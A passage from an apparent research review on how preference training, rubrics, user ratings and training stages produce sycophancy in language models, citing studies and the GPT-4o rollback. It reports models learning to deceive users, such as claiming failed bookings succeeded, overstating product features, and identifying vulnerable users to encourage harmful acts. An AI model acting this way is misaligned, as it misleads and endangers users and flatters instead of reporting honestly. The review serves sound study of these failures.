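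Changing only the question had a weaker effect. Asking which path had "better immediate outcomes", instead of which one people preferred, moved them slightly towards counting points. Asking which path reflected "better decision-making" didn't produce a reliable change. In a version of the game that involved chance, a third wording moved people towards a method the researchers hadn't intended.

Raters who conform to an algorithm's assumptions don't always provide better data. In the first game, training people to count points produced a reward function that led to comparatively poor play, while training people to judge decisions improved play.

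The difference between outcomes and decisions also matters for advice about risk. Someone who eats the reheated rice and stays well has made a bad decision but had a good outcome. Raters might therefore choose better if asked which answer would lead to a better decision rather than which one they prefer. This is speculative, since Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues studied about ten people per group playing games and didn't measure sycophancy or test answers in words. They also note that the distinction mostly disappears when raters judge single responses, as they usually do in language model training.

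Rewording a question is nearly free, while training takes time and can exhaust raters. Neither gives a rater facts they don't have.

### Showing raters the consequences

Another approach is to delay the rating until the rater knows what happened. Raters who judge an answer immediately have to predict how useful it will be, and the answer itself can make them too optimistic. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) removes the need for this prediction by simulating the outcome before raters judge the answer.

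The main test used two shopping chatbots that knew the features of three products. The customer had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and had to rely on the chatbot to find out which products met it. A larger language model played the customer and chose one conversation from each pair. For one chatbot it chose immediately, and for the other it chose after learning whether the purchase met the requirement.

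The researchers then had 200 people use the trained chatbots and scored each decision as 0 if the person bought nothing and −1 if the product didn't meet the requirement. Otherwise, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price the person paid.

| Result | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
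| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average decision score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People were initially about equally satisfied with the two chatbots, although the first had learned to make products sound better than they were. In one example, it claimed that two products had 8K resolution when neither did. Immediate ratings alone would have given a developer no reason to prefer the second chatbot.

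Liang and colleagues measured sycophancy with part of the TrustLLM benchmark, where a lower score is better. The original model scored 0.685. Training on immediate feedback raised the score to 0.700, and training on feedback given after the outcome lowered it to 0.667. The changes are small but in the expected direction, and the training conversations were all about shopping.

The method takes extra computation and needs a simulator that predicts outcomes reasonably well. Liang and colleagues point out that the simulator needn't be given the chatbot's answer, so the chatbot can't gain by distorting the prediction. But the simulator can be wrong for other reasons. If it contains the user's misconception about reheated rice, it will predict that people can eat the rice without harm, which will make the wrong answer look right.

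Rare harms are also hard to judge from a single simulated outcome, whereas one outcome is enough to show whether a television has 8K resolution. When a harm is rare, an accurate simulation, like a real outcome, will usually show someone who stays well, which favours an answer that denies the risk.

Showing many simulated outcomes at once could fix this. Suppose a food makes one person in ten ill, and one answer puts the risk at zero while another puts it at 10%. The rater sees 50 simulated people who ate the food and picks the forecast closer to the share who fell ill. The rater still only picks a winner, but the correct forecast wins whenever at least three of the 50 fall ill, which is about 89% of the time. This works only if the simulator has roughly the right rate of illness, and for many risks that rate is the hardest thing to know.

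### Rubrics for AI judges

When an AI judge replaces human raters, the developer instructs it with a rubric, a written list of what to reward. The judge can apply the rubric far more consistently than a crowdworker would, including any part that encourages sycophancy.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write two rubrics for each of 20 values, such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. One rubric emphasized the value and the other emphasized its opposite. The researchers didn't mention sycophancy in their request, but some of the rubrics encouraged it. The supportiveness rubric rewarded answers that "validate" users' views, and the social harmony rubric favoured avoiding contentious corrections even when the user had the facts wrong.

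The researchers trained a separate copy of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with each rubric. The policy wrote several answers to a prompt, and the judge gave each one a score r. The training signal for an answer was approximately

(r − μ) / σ

where μ is the average score for that prompt's answers and σ is their standard deviation. Because of the division by σ, small differences in scores can have as much influence as large ones. If a prompt's answers differ mainly in how much they validate the user, even a slight preference for validation can produce a strong training signal.

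After 1,000 training steps, the models inappropriately agreed with users 39.88% of the time on average when the rubric emphasized the value and 36.93% when it emphasized the opposite, a gap of 2.95 percentage points. The rate was 37.89% for a model trained with a neutral rubric. The gap was positive for all 20 values and largest for supportiveness, at 5.98 points. The average gap had grown from 0.34 points after ten steps to 1.66 after 500, so longer training might have widened it further.

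This is direct evidence that a judge's instructions can affect sycophancy, but it doesn't show how common the problem is, because the researchers had looked for values likely to cause it. When they repeated the test with 20 randomly selected values, some increased sycophancy and others reduced it. The choice of rubric also accounts for only a small part of the total sycophancy, since even the models trained to suppress these values agreed inappropriately more than a third of the time.

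Changing a rubric is much cheaper than paying people to check facts. But suppressing supportiveness could make an assistant needlessly cold. Suppressing the selected values also reduced inappropriate agreement by only about one point on average compared with the neutral rubric. It may be better to keep supportiveness and define it more carefully, for example by stating that a supportive answer corrects beliefs that could hurt the user. Human raters would probably benefit from the same clarification, because they too may assume that being supportive means agreeing.

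## When users rate their own conversations

Most of the raters discussed so far were paid to judge answers. Companies also collect ratings from the people who use their assistants, mostly through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. People tend to rate an assistant more highly when it takes their side. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a sycophantic update to ChatGPT that had been trained partly on user ratings. But no one seems to have tested whether users reward sycophancy more than paid raters do.

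A hired rater usually judges answers to a stranger's question. If the stranger believes that reheating makes the rice safe, the rater may not share that belief and has no pride at stake when the assistant corrects it. A user who rates the reply to their own message often does hold the belief, so they are the one being corrected. Hired raters also typically compare two answers, while a user typically sees one and rates it only if they feel like it.

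Hired raters can also be the users whose conversations they rate. The crowdworkers who produced HH-RLHF chatted with the assistant and chose between its replies to their own messages.

### A conjecture about who writes the prompt

Shapira and colleagues conjecture about shared misconceptions, where people write a mistaken belief into a prompt and then reward the answer that confirms it. They expect author-coupled ratings, which come from the people who wrote the prompts, to produce more sycophantic reward models and policies than ratings from separate people.

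Suppose that one person in five believes that reheating makes the rice safe. Believers pick the agreeing answer 80% of the time, and everyone else picks it 30% of the time. Separate raters, drawn from the whole population, pick it

0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 30% = 40%

of the time, which gives a score gap of 0.405 in favor of correction. If the people who wrote the prompts do the rating, all of them are believers. They pick the agreeing answer 80% of the time, and the gap is 1.39 in favor of agreement. For a policy that starts out agreeing half the time, training at β = 2 would lower agreement to 31% with separate raters and raise it to 94% with the authors. The population holds the same opinions in both cases, and only the assignment of raters to prompts has changed.

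Separate raters help much less when many people share the user's mistake. If nine people in ten believed the rice was safe, separate raters would pick the agreeing answer 75% of the time. The effect also depends on users believing what they write, but some people state a belief because they doubt it and want someone to check it.

Shapira and colleagues don't test the conjecture, and no one else seems to have tested it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena's voters preferred agreeable answers to invalid moral claims, which fits the conjecture. But HH-RLHF's crowdworkers were also rating answers to their own messages and showed a much weaker preference on such claims, so something else must explain the difference between those two datasets.

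A proper test of the conjecture would use prompts that contain false beliefs. The person who wrote each prompt and a stranger would rate the same answers, and researchers would train one reward model on the writers' ratings and another on the strangers'. *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (2025) collected ratings in a similar way to study conversational style. Crowdworkers rated conversations they had taken part in, and three other people then rated the same conversations as if they had been the users.

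### How people rate an assistant that takes their side

There is better evidence on the narrower question of whether people give higher ratings to an assistant that sides with them. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026, *Science*) reports three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. The paper shares some authors with *ELEPHANT*.

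In the first two experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in one of four personal disputes, based on online posts in which other readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Without knowing this verdict, participants read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of their behavior. One experiment also varied how warm and human the reply sounded, and the other varied whether participants thought it came from a person or an AI. In the third experiment, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict from their own lives with an assistant that either took their side or didn't.

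The table shows the estimated effect of taking the person's side, in points on a seven-point scale.

| Rating | Imagined conflict, tone varied | Imagined conflict, source varied | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in its competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in its integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Willingness to use it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
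| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

So people preferred the replies that made them less willing to apologize. They also often called the sycophantic assistant "objective", "fair" or "honest", which suggests that many didn't notice it was taking their side. Asking users to rate an assistant's honesty might therefore not solve the problem.

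These results matter for user ratings because each participant judged one assistant without seeing an alternative, much as a user does with a thumbs-up button. A reward model trained on such ratings would probably learn to give higher scores to responses that endorse the user, and optimization could then amplify that difference.

These experiments provide less evidence about hired raters, because no participant judged a stranger's conversation. Even those who read about imaginary disputes rated the reply from the user's point of view. The effects were smaller for people's own conflicts, but this may not count against the conjecture, because the experiments also differed in the length of the exchange and in the disputes.

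Some of the agreement in the live chats may also have been warranted, since nobody established who was right in those conflicts. The experiments compared endorsement with disapproval, so people's dislike of being blamed could explain part of the effect. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral reply because people often took neutral replies as support.

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. Three were instructed to be objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic, and the fourth was an ordinary assistant with no special instructions. About 200 people discussed policy questions such as a four-day working week with one of these versions, and another 198 got feedback on emails they had written.

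Participants found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and less trustworthy than the ordinary one. But the two sycophantic versions didn't get significantly higher ratings than the ordinary one. Each study had roughly 50 people per version, so small differences could have gone undetected.

The ordinary version was already fairly sycophantic. In a separate test where a simulated user repeatedly disputed the answers, its accuracy was 59.6%, compared with 81.9% for the objective version and 8.7% for the strongly sycophantic one. Ratings like these would give a developer a reason not to make the assistant more objective, but little reason to make it more sycophantic. However, the policy questions had no right answers, so participants who disliked the objective version weren't necessarily rejecting correct answers.

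Other evidence also suggests that users like validation only up to a point. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), participants generally found replies warmest when they affirmed the user but kept some balance. In most conditions, more flattering replies seemed less warm. This limit may not protect against sycophancy that users are less likely to notice, such as leaving out a warning.

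### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on April 24 and 25, 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel anger and urge impulsive actions. By Sunday, April 27, the company had noticed a problem. It changed the model's system prompt that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

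OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. In a second account, published on May 2, it explained that it trains its models on several reward signals at once, covering qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how memory was used, and brought in fresher data.

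Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI added that user feedback can favor agreeable responses and had probably amplified the shift.

A made-up example shows how harmless-looking changes can combine in this way. Suppose correction earns 0.4 points more total reward than agreement, and each of two changes shifts the difference by 0.3 points in favor of agreement. Either change alone leaves correction ahead by 0.1, but together they put agreement ahead by 0.2. If a policy starts out agreeing half the time, training at β = 5 would produce 12% agreement with neither change, 38% with one and 73% with both. A test for sycophancy would detect the increase from 12% to 38%, but a test of general quality might miss it.

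OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. Its offline evaluations, which covered areas such as math, coding, chat and personality, generally looked good. So did its A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried the new model and OpenAI compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those for the old one. The A/B tests were unlikely to catch the problem because, like the training, they relied on what users liked. If users give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them, a model that agrees more will do well in both.

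Some of OpenAI's expert testers noticed that the model "felt" slightly off. They didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. The company weighed their unease against the positive results and released the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat problems with a model's behavior as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let some users try certain models early. In its first account, it promised to change how it used feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". It didn't say it would stop training on thumbs ratings, and it still described them as often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

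The episode is good evidence that a company can make a widely used assistant more sycophantic by changing its reward signals. It is weaker evidence about thumbs ratings in particular, because OpenAI changed several things at once and published no results that separate their effects. The episode also doesn't show that ordinary preference comparisons encourage sycophancy. OpenAI says its primary reward signal restrained sycophancy, although it doesn't say what data that signal came from.

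### What Meta learned from users' reactions

Meta has published a cleaner test of training on user feedback, though it didn't measure sycophancy. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a user of the Meta AI chatbot would give a response a Love reaction (a heart). They trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that differed only in how much weight this score received alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. They compared these in live A/B tests, with at least a million prompts each.

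| Weight on predicted Love | Love reactions | Helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so the model learned to say goodbye, sometimes before the user had finished. It also became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart, so the 28% increase meant about three more hearts per 10,000 messages. The training signal came from a small and probably unusual share of conversations.

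Two details suggest that the same method could encourage sycophancy. The Love reward model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, and users gave hearts to factual answers they believed were correct. Someone who thinks the rice is safe would presumably give a heart to an answer that says so. The reward model also sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals, because users seldom reward refusals. It may give low scores to corrections too, but Han and colleagues didn't test this.

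Meta has since become more cautious about such signals, at least for its social chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), Meta's report on training them, calls models that predict thumbs-up ratings, or whether a user will continue the conversation, "unsuitable for direct optimization" by reinforcement learning. Users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when pleasantries are common, and the report links this to ChatGPT's sycophancy. A pleasantry such as "have a good night" isn't sycophantic in itself, but it earns approval without improving the advice.

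Users also seldom give clarifying questions a thumbs-up, even if the questions lead to better answers later. Training on thumbs ratings would therefore discourage an assistant from asking them, which could be a serious problem when users ask about risk. For example, an assistant may need to ask how long cooked rice sat out before it can advise whether it is safe to eat.

Meta now uses these predictions only as extra scores when it picks the best of several responses as training examples. This limits how far the model can exploit them, because it can learn only from responses an existing model already writes. But picking the best of several responses can still amplify a preference for agreement. User behavior also still guides the product because Meta judges new versions by A/B tests of engagement. The main response metrics listed in the report include positive sentiment and preachiness, but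 not agreement with false claims.

### Simulated users and the vulnerable few

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, because it would be unethical to train a chatbot on real people to see whether it learns to harm them. They repeatedly trained Llama 3 8B on conversations these users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down, using a method that learns from single ratings instead of pairs.

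On political questions, the model learned to agree strongly with users' views, however extreme. It learned to claim that failed trip bookings had succeeded, because simulated users disliked hearing about errors. In conversations modeled on therapy, it learned to encourage users who wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, because they rewarded it for supporting them.

The most worrying result came from a version of the therapy test in which only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognize these users from their background information and to encourage only them, while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. The majority's feedback didn't prevent this because a policy can respond differently to different prompts. If it can identify which users reward validation, it gets the highest total reward by validating them and advising everyone else properly.

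Common safeguards worked only partly. Mixing in conventional safety data helped little, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Using an AI judge to remove harmful conversations often reduced the problem, but in the booking test the model stopped lying and started talking users out of the trip. The trained models often scored about the same as before on standard sycophancy tests, so the tests OpenAI promised may miss this kind of failure unless they include the users and topics where it appears.

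These experiments show what training can do when feedback rewards harm, but they don't measure how often real users give such feedback. The researchers designed the vulnerable users to reward bad advice and simulated most of them with small language models. Training on feedback from Meta's real users produced milder changes, but the tests looked for average shifts in tone and quality, which could hide harm to a small group.

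Williams and colleagues also give a reason to expect hired raters to be safer that doesn't depend on what the raters believe. A model usually knows nothing about the hired rater who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. When users do the rating, it can also learn to exploit what they have revealed about themselves. Hired raters lose this advantage when they chat with the model themselves, as they did for HH-RLHF.

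### What users know better

Despite these problems, researchers have good reasons to listen to users. Han and colleagues argue that hired annotators apply researchers' guidelines and may not share users' priorities. A user also knows things that an annotator can only guess, such as whether a recipe suited the ingredients in the house, whether a program ran, or whether a condolence letter sounded right.

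Users are also often right about things no one else can check, such as how their boss treated them. A separate rater may prefer a reply that is needlessly suspicious of the user's account, and the user would be right to reject it. A developer who discarded user ratings to avoid sycophancy would lose this information and could end up with an assistant that argues with people about their own lives.

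Not all users want validation, either. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), which analyzes posts about ChatGPT, found people complaining that ChatGPT would validate anything, so its praise had become meaningless. Others valued the praise as emotional support. People who write such posts aren't typical users, but their complaints show that at least some users would reward an honest correction if they recognized one.

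It's probably sensible to trust user ratings on tone, relevance and whether an answer worked, and to have someone else judge factual accuracy and danger. Adding the two scores isn't enough, because a large bonus for pleasing the user can outweigh a penalty for a false claim. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding Love reactions only when a response already has a high helpfulness score. They propose this to stop the model from saying needless goodbyes, but a developer could apply the same rule to accuracy, so that users' approval affects only the choice among answers that have passed a factual check. Whoever checks the facts would still need to know about the toxin.

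## How much of a model's sycophancy comes from preference training

Better raters can only remove the sycophancy that preference training adds. A model goes through pretraining and usually SFT before preference training, and it could have learned to agree with users at either stage. Many researchers still assume that most sycophancy comes from preference training, partly because Sharma and colleagues found that raters reward answers that match the user's views.

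Most companies release only the finished model, which makes it hard to check how much of its sycophancy comes from preference training. A few developers publish a copy of the model from the end of each training stage (a checkpoint), along with most of the training data. Researchers can then give every checkpoint the same test and see at which stage sycophancy rises. Three studies from 2026 did this, and their results seem to conflict.

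### Sycophancy before and after preference training

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested models with 3 to 8 billion parameters from three open families: SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3. OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 use DPO for preference training, and SmolLM3 uses a similar method called APO.

They gave each checkpoint three tests. SycEval follows math and medical questions with rebuttals that argue for a wrong answer. The score is the share of rebuttals that turn a right answer into a wrong one. The opinion test uses Perez and colleagues' prompts and measures how often the model agrees with the user's stated views, so 50% is neutral. ELEPHANT scores replies to personal questions and statements for the social sycophancy that Cheng and colleagues looked for in preference data.

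| Test | Model | Pretrained | After SFT | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Opinions | OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Opinions | Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
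| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

In every row, the SFT model's score is at least 92% of the preference-trained model's. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Decreases elsewhere nearly offset these gains, so the average increase across all nine was about 0.3 points.

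The 92% figure understates the effect of preference training in some cases, because it compares total scores and the pretrained models didn't start at zero. On the opinion test, Tülu 3 rose by 12.7 points during SFT and another 7.2 during DPO, so DPO accounts for more than a third of the increase across those two stages. Averages can also hide changes in opposite directions. When people described conflicts in which other readers had blamed them, DPO made OLMo 3 validate them more often (from 74.0% to 87.6%) but accept their framing less often (from 87.7% to 70.5%).

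OLMo 3's opinion score rose by 11.7 points during its last training stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. This was the largest increase after SFT, bigger than any from DPO or APO. Yang and colleagues don't explain the rise, but it means that comparing an SFT model with a finished one can overstate the effect of preference training.

The scores for pretrained models are harder to interpret because these models often ramble or invent further questions. Only 15% to 48% of their ELEPHANT responses were coherent and relevant, and the table's ELEPHANT scores for them use only those responses. Part of the increase at SFT may still come from models learning to give advice at all, since text that doesn't address the user can't validate the user.

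### Looking for sycophancy in the training data

To find out which training data might be responsible, Yang and colleagues extracted an agreement direction from each model's activations, much as Fein and colleagues did with reward models. Adding this direction to the activations made SmolLM3 and Tülu 3 clearly more sycophantic in open-ended replies but had less effect on OLMo 3. Yang and colleagues then measured how strongly samples of the training data activated the direction.

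SFT and preference data scored about equally for sycophancy per example in SmolLM3. Preference data scored somewhat higher in OLMo 3 and lower in Tülu 3. But the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples as preference pairs, and the four highest-scoring datasets in each family were all SFT data. Yang and colleagues conclude that models probably get most of their exposure to sycophancy during SFT.

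This is weaker evidence than the test scores. The highest-scoring dataset for OLMo 3 consists of math problems about named people, such as a farmer who weighs his cattle to check a news report. That example isn't sycophantic, so the direction may partly track personal or cheerful language. Chosen answers also scored higher than rejected ones in all three families, which suggests that preference training favors whatever the direction measures. Counting examples also assumes that an SFT example and a preference pair have similar effects, which other evidence contradicts.

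### A preference stage that more than doubled sycophancy

Blank and colleagues provide that evidence with a test of 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study answered correctly. After each answer, the user objected without suggesting an alternative, in one of 11 ways that ranged from "Are you sure?" to a claim that a textbook contradicted the answer. On this test, OLMo 3's rate of switching to a wrong answer rose from 12% after SFT to 32% after DPO.

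The preference pairs contained no overt examples of this behavior, so the increase seems to have come from which models wrote the answers. In about half the pairs, Qwen3-32B wrote the preferred answer and Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one. For most of the others, GPT-4.1 judged answers from a pool of 23 models.

A short derivation shows how such pairs could pass on a trait that nobody selected. Suppose model C writes every preferred answer and model R every rejected one, and write p_C(y) and p_R(y) for the probability that each model writes answer y. Given two answers to a prompt, y₁ and y₂, Bayes' rule gives the log-odds that y₁ is the preferred one:

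ln(p_C(y₁) / p_R(y₁)) − ln(p_C(y₂) / p_R(y₂))

This is a difference between two scores, just as in the Bradley-Terry model, so the scores that best fit the labels are

r(y) = ln(p_C(y) / p_R(y))

DPO therefore makes the policy more likely to write whatever C writes more often than R does, even when that has nothing to do with why C's answers are better. Blank and colleagues approximate the effect on sycophancy as ln(s_C/s_R), where s_C and s_R are the rates at which C and R give in to objections.

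They tested this by training the OLMo 3 SFT model on answers from 15 pairs of models. The log-ratio accounted for about three-quarters of the variation in how often the trained models gave in. The table shows six of the pairs, with each writer's own rate in parentheses.

| Preferred answers from | Rejected answers from | ln(s_C/s_R) | Trained model gives in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | 3.1 | 38.1% |
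| Qwen3-4B (6.7%) | Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | 2.4 | 28.0% |
| Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | Qwen3-14B (5.3%) | 0.9 | 15.8% |
| OLMo-2-7B (46.4%) | OLMo-2-32B (27.1%) | 0.5 | 17.9% |
| OLMo-2-32B (27.1%) | OLMo-2-7B (46.4%) | −0.5 | 11.9% |
| Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | −3.1 | 0.6% |

The ratio of the preferred writer's rate of sycophancy to the rejected writer's matters more than the preferred writer's rate alone. Qwen3-4B rarely gives in, but training on its answers had a larger effect than training on those of OLMo-2-7B, because the rejected answers paired with Qwen3-4B's came from Qwen3-0.6B, which almost never gives in.

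The two OLMo 2 rows help rule out the possibility that the trained models were responding to differences in ability rather than sycophancy. A bigger gap in one usually comes with a bigger gap in the other, but in OLMo 2 the smaller model is more sycophantic. Training that preferred the smaller model's answers increased sycophancy, while training that preferred the larger model's answers left it roughly unchanged.

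The last row uses the first row's labels in reverse. This nearly eliminates giving in, but it isn't a practical remedy because accuracy on the full set of exam questions fell from 58% to 39%. Part of that drop came from long answers that the test cut off before they named an option.

Blank and colleagues also trained the SFT model to imitate the preferred answers, without contrasting them with the rejected ones. The rate rose only to 21%, less than half the increase from DPO. Six other methods that use the contrast raised it to between 32% and 45%. The same answers can therefore have a much larger effect as preference data than as SFT data, so Yang's count of examples may understate the influence of preference training.

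### Why deleting bad pairs may not help

To reduce sycophancy, a developer might have a person or a language model read every preference pair and delete those that reward it. This should help when the pairs visibly favor agreement. It would have done little for OLMo 3, where the sycophancy seems to come from small effects of many pairs that look harmless.

Deleting up to 60,000 suspect pairs out of roughly 260,000 had little effect. Blank and colleagues also trained on random samples of the pairs written by the two Qwen models. The trained model gave in 14% of the time with 10,000 pairs, 27% with 50,000, and 31% with 75,000, which is about the same as the official model. A developer could delete more than 70% of the data at random and still get a model that gives in about as often.

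Choosing more carefully which models write the answers looks more promising. Developers could measure how often each candidate model gives in and pair models with similar rates, or use a judge to select answers from a varied pool, as Blank and colleagues suggest. When Qwen3-14B replaced Qwen3-0.6B as the writer of rejected answers, the trained model gave in 15.8% of the time instead of 38.1%, and its exam accuracy was only one point lower. The study doesn't report whether the model's answers became worse in other ways, and the model might well learn less from a weaker contrast between good and bad answers.

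Tülu 3 also shows how much the effect of preference training depends on which models write the answers. Its official preference data contains answers from a varied pool of models, judged by GPT, and DPO on this data reduced giving in from 11% to 7%. When Blank and colleagues kept the prompts but used answers from Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B instead, the rate rose to 27%.

### Following a claim and backing down

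*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers disagree partly because they measure two different behaviors. A model may defer to a claim in the prompt, such as "I think the answer is B", or abandon its initial answer when the user objects.

They also point out that a model can change its answer less often without being any less influenced by the user. Suppose the model's own answer has probability p(own) and the answer the user suggests has probability p(suggested). The model's lead on the question is

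gap = ln p(own) − ln p(suggested)

and the push is how much the gap shrinks when the suggestion is added to the prompt. For the suggestion to become the model's answer, the push must be at least as large as the original gap.

For example, a pretrained model might give the right answer a probability of 60% and a wrong one 20%. The gap is ln 3, or about 1.1, so a suggestion with a push of 2 toward the wrong answer would change the model's answer. After further training, the model might give the same two answers 98% and 1%, a gap of about 4.6. A suggestion with a push of 3 would then influence the model more but leave its answer unchanged. Counting changed answers would therefore make the trained model look less sycophantic.

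Yao and colleagues measured both quantities in 13 checkpoints from five model lineages, mostly using exam questions. Post-training (everything after pretraining) made the median lead two to twenty times as large but usually changed accuracy by only a few points. This added firmness makes wrong answers harder to change too, so a better-informed user would have more trouble correcting a model that wrongly answered that the rice was safe.

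*Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans, 2026) separates the same two components. It found that instruction tuning makes models more robust mainly by increasing their lead, although its overall effect on robustness reverses with model size.

Every pretrained model that Yao and colleagues tested deferred to claims in the prompt. These models also gave some sources more weight than others, for example a professor over a stranger who is usually wrong. In 196 of 200 such comparisons, the claim that had more influence on the pretrained model also had more influence on its finished version.

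Part of this deference comes from the mere mention of an option. Stating "One of the listed options is B" had at least half as much effect as saying that a professor had chosen B. In pretrained models, the user's opinion added only about one unit to the effect of a mere mention. Post-training increased the influence of the user and the professor considerably in three lineages but hardly at all in those built on Llama 3.1.

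When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the pretrained models mostly kept their answers. Every post-trained model backed down more often than its pretrained version, even on questions where the two were equally firm. Post-trained models dropped a right answer more than half the time on the fifth of questions where they were least firm, and still did so 6% to 52% of the time on the fifth where they were most firm.

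The models already backed down after SFT, and DPO increased this behavior in OLMo 2 but reduced it in Tülu 3. This study therefore suggests that both SFT and preference training affect the behavior, and that the effect of preference training depends on the recipe.

The results for pretrained models are less settled. Yao and colleagues cite work by Genadi and colleagues in which pretrained models of 3 to 4 billion parameters abandoned their answers about half the time after a bare challenge. They had to leave out pretrained OLMo 2 because it stopped giving usable answers in the second turn. Researchers also use different formats to get a pretrained model to hold a conversation, which could affect the results.

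*How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reaches a different conclusion about claims in the prompt. It tests seven kinds of misleading cue, including a suggested answer, irrelevant facts and examples with wrong labels. In four of five model families, the pretrained model switched from a right answer to the one the cue favored only 0.2% to 4% as many times as the finished model. In the fifth, Qwen2.5, the pretrained model switched about one and a half times as often as the finished one.

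This conflicts with Yao's finding that post-trained models follow a suggestion less often than their pretrained versions. Only one of Gupta's cues is an explicit suggestion, and it left by far the clearest trace in the pretrained models' activations, which fits Yao's result somewhat better. Counting switched answers could also make some pretrained models look more resistant than they are, because a model that gave the same letter regardless of the question would almost never switch. Neither possibility fully explains the conflict. Gupta and colleagues compared only pretrained and finished models, so their results can't separate the effects of SFT from those of preference training.

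### How far the results agree

Yang and Blank both tested the same OLMo 3 checkpoints, so the gap between a 3-point and a 19-point increase must come from their tests. The most important difference is probably what the user says. In every SycEval rebuttal, the user names a wrong answer, often with an invented explanation or citation. Half of these rebuttals come before the question, so they test deference to a claim in the prompt. Blank's main test uses only bare objections.

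Blank and colleagues also ran a smaller test with six objections that named a wrong answer, which allows a closer comparison:

| Model | Test | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | Bare objection (Blank) | 12.5% | 31.6% |
| OLMo 3 | Objection naming a wrong answer (Blank) | 97.5% | 96.7% |
| OLMo 3 | Rebuttal naming a wrong answer (Yang) | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| Tülu 3 | Bare objection (Blank) | 11.4% | 7.0% |
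| Tülu 3 | Objection naming a wrong answer (Blank) | 71.4% | 61.2% |
| Tülu 3 | Rebuttal naming a wrong answer (Yang) | 50.9% | 45.1% |

When the user names an answer, both studies find that DPO changed OLMo 3's sycophancy very little. But in the second row, OLMo 3 already gave in 97.5% of the time before DPO, so the rate could hardly have risen even if DPO had strengthened the underlying tendency. Both studies find less of this sycophancy in Tülu 3 after DPO, and Yao and colleagues also find that it backed down less.

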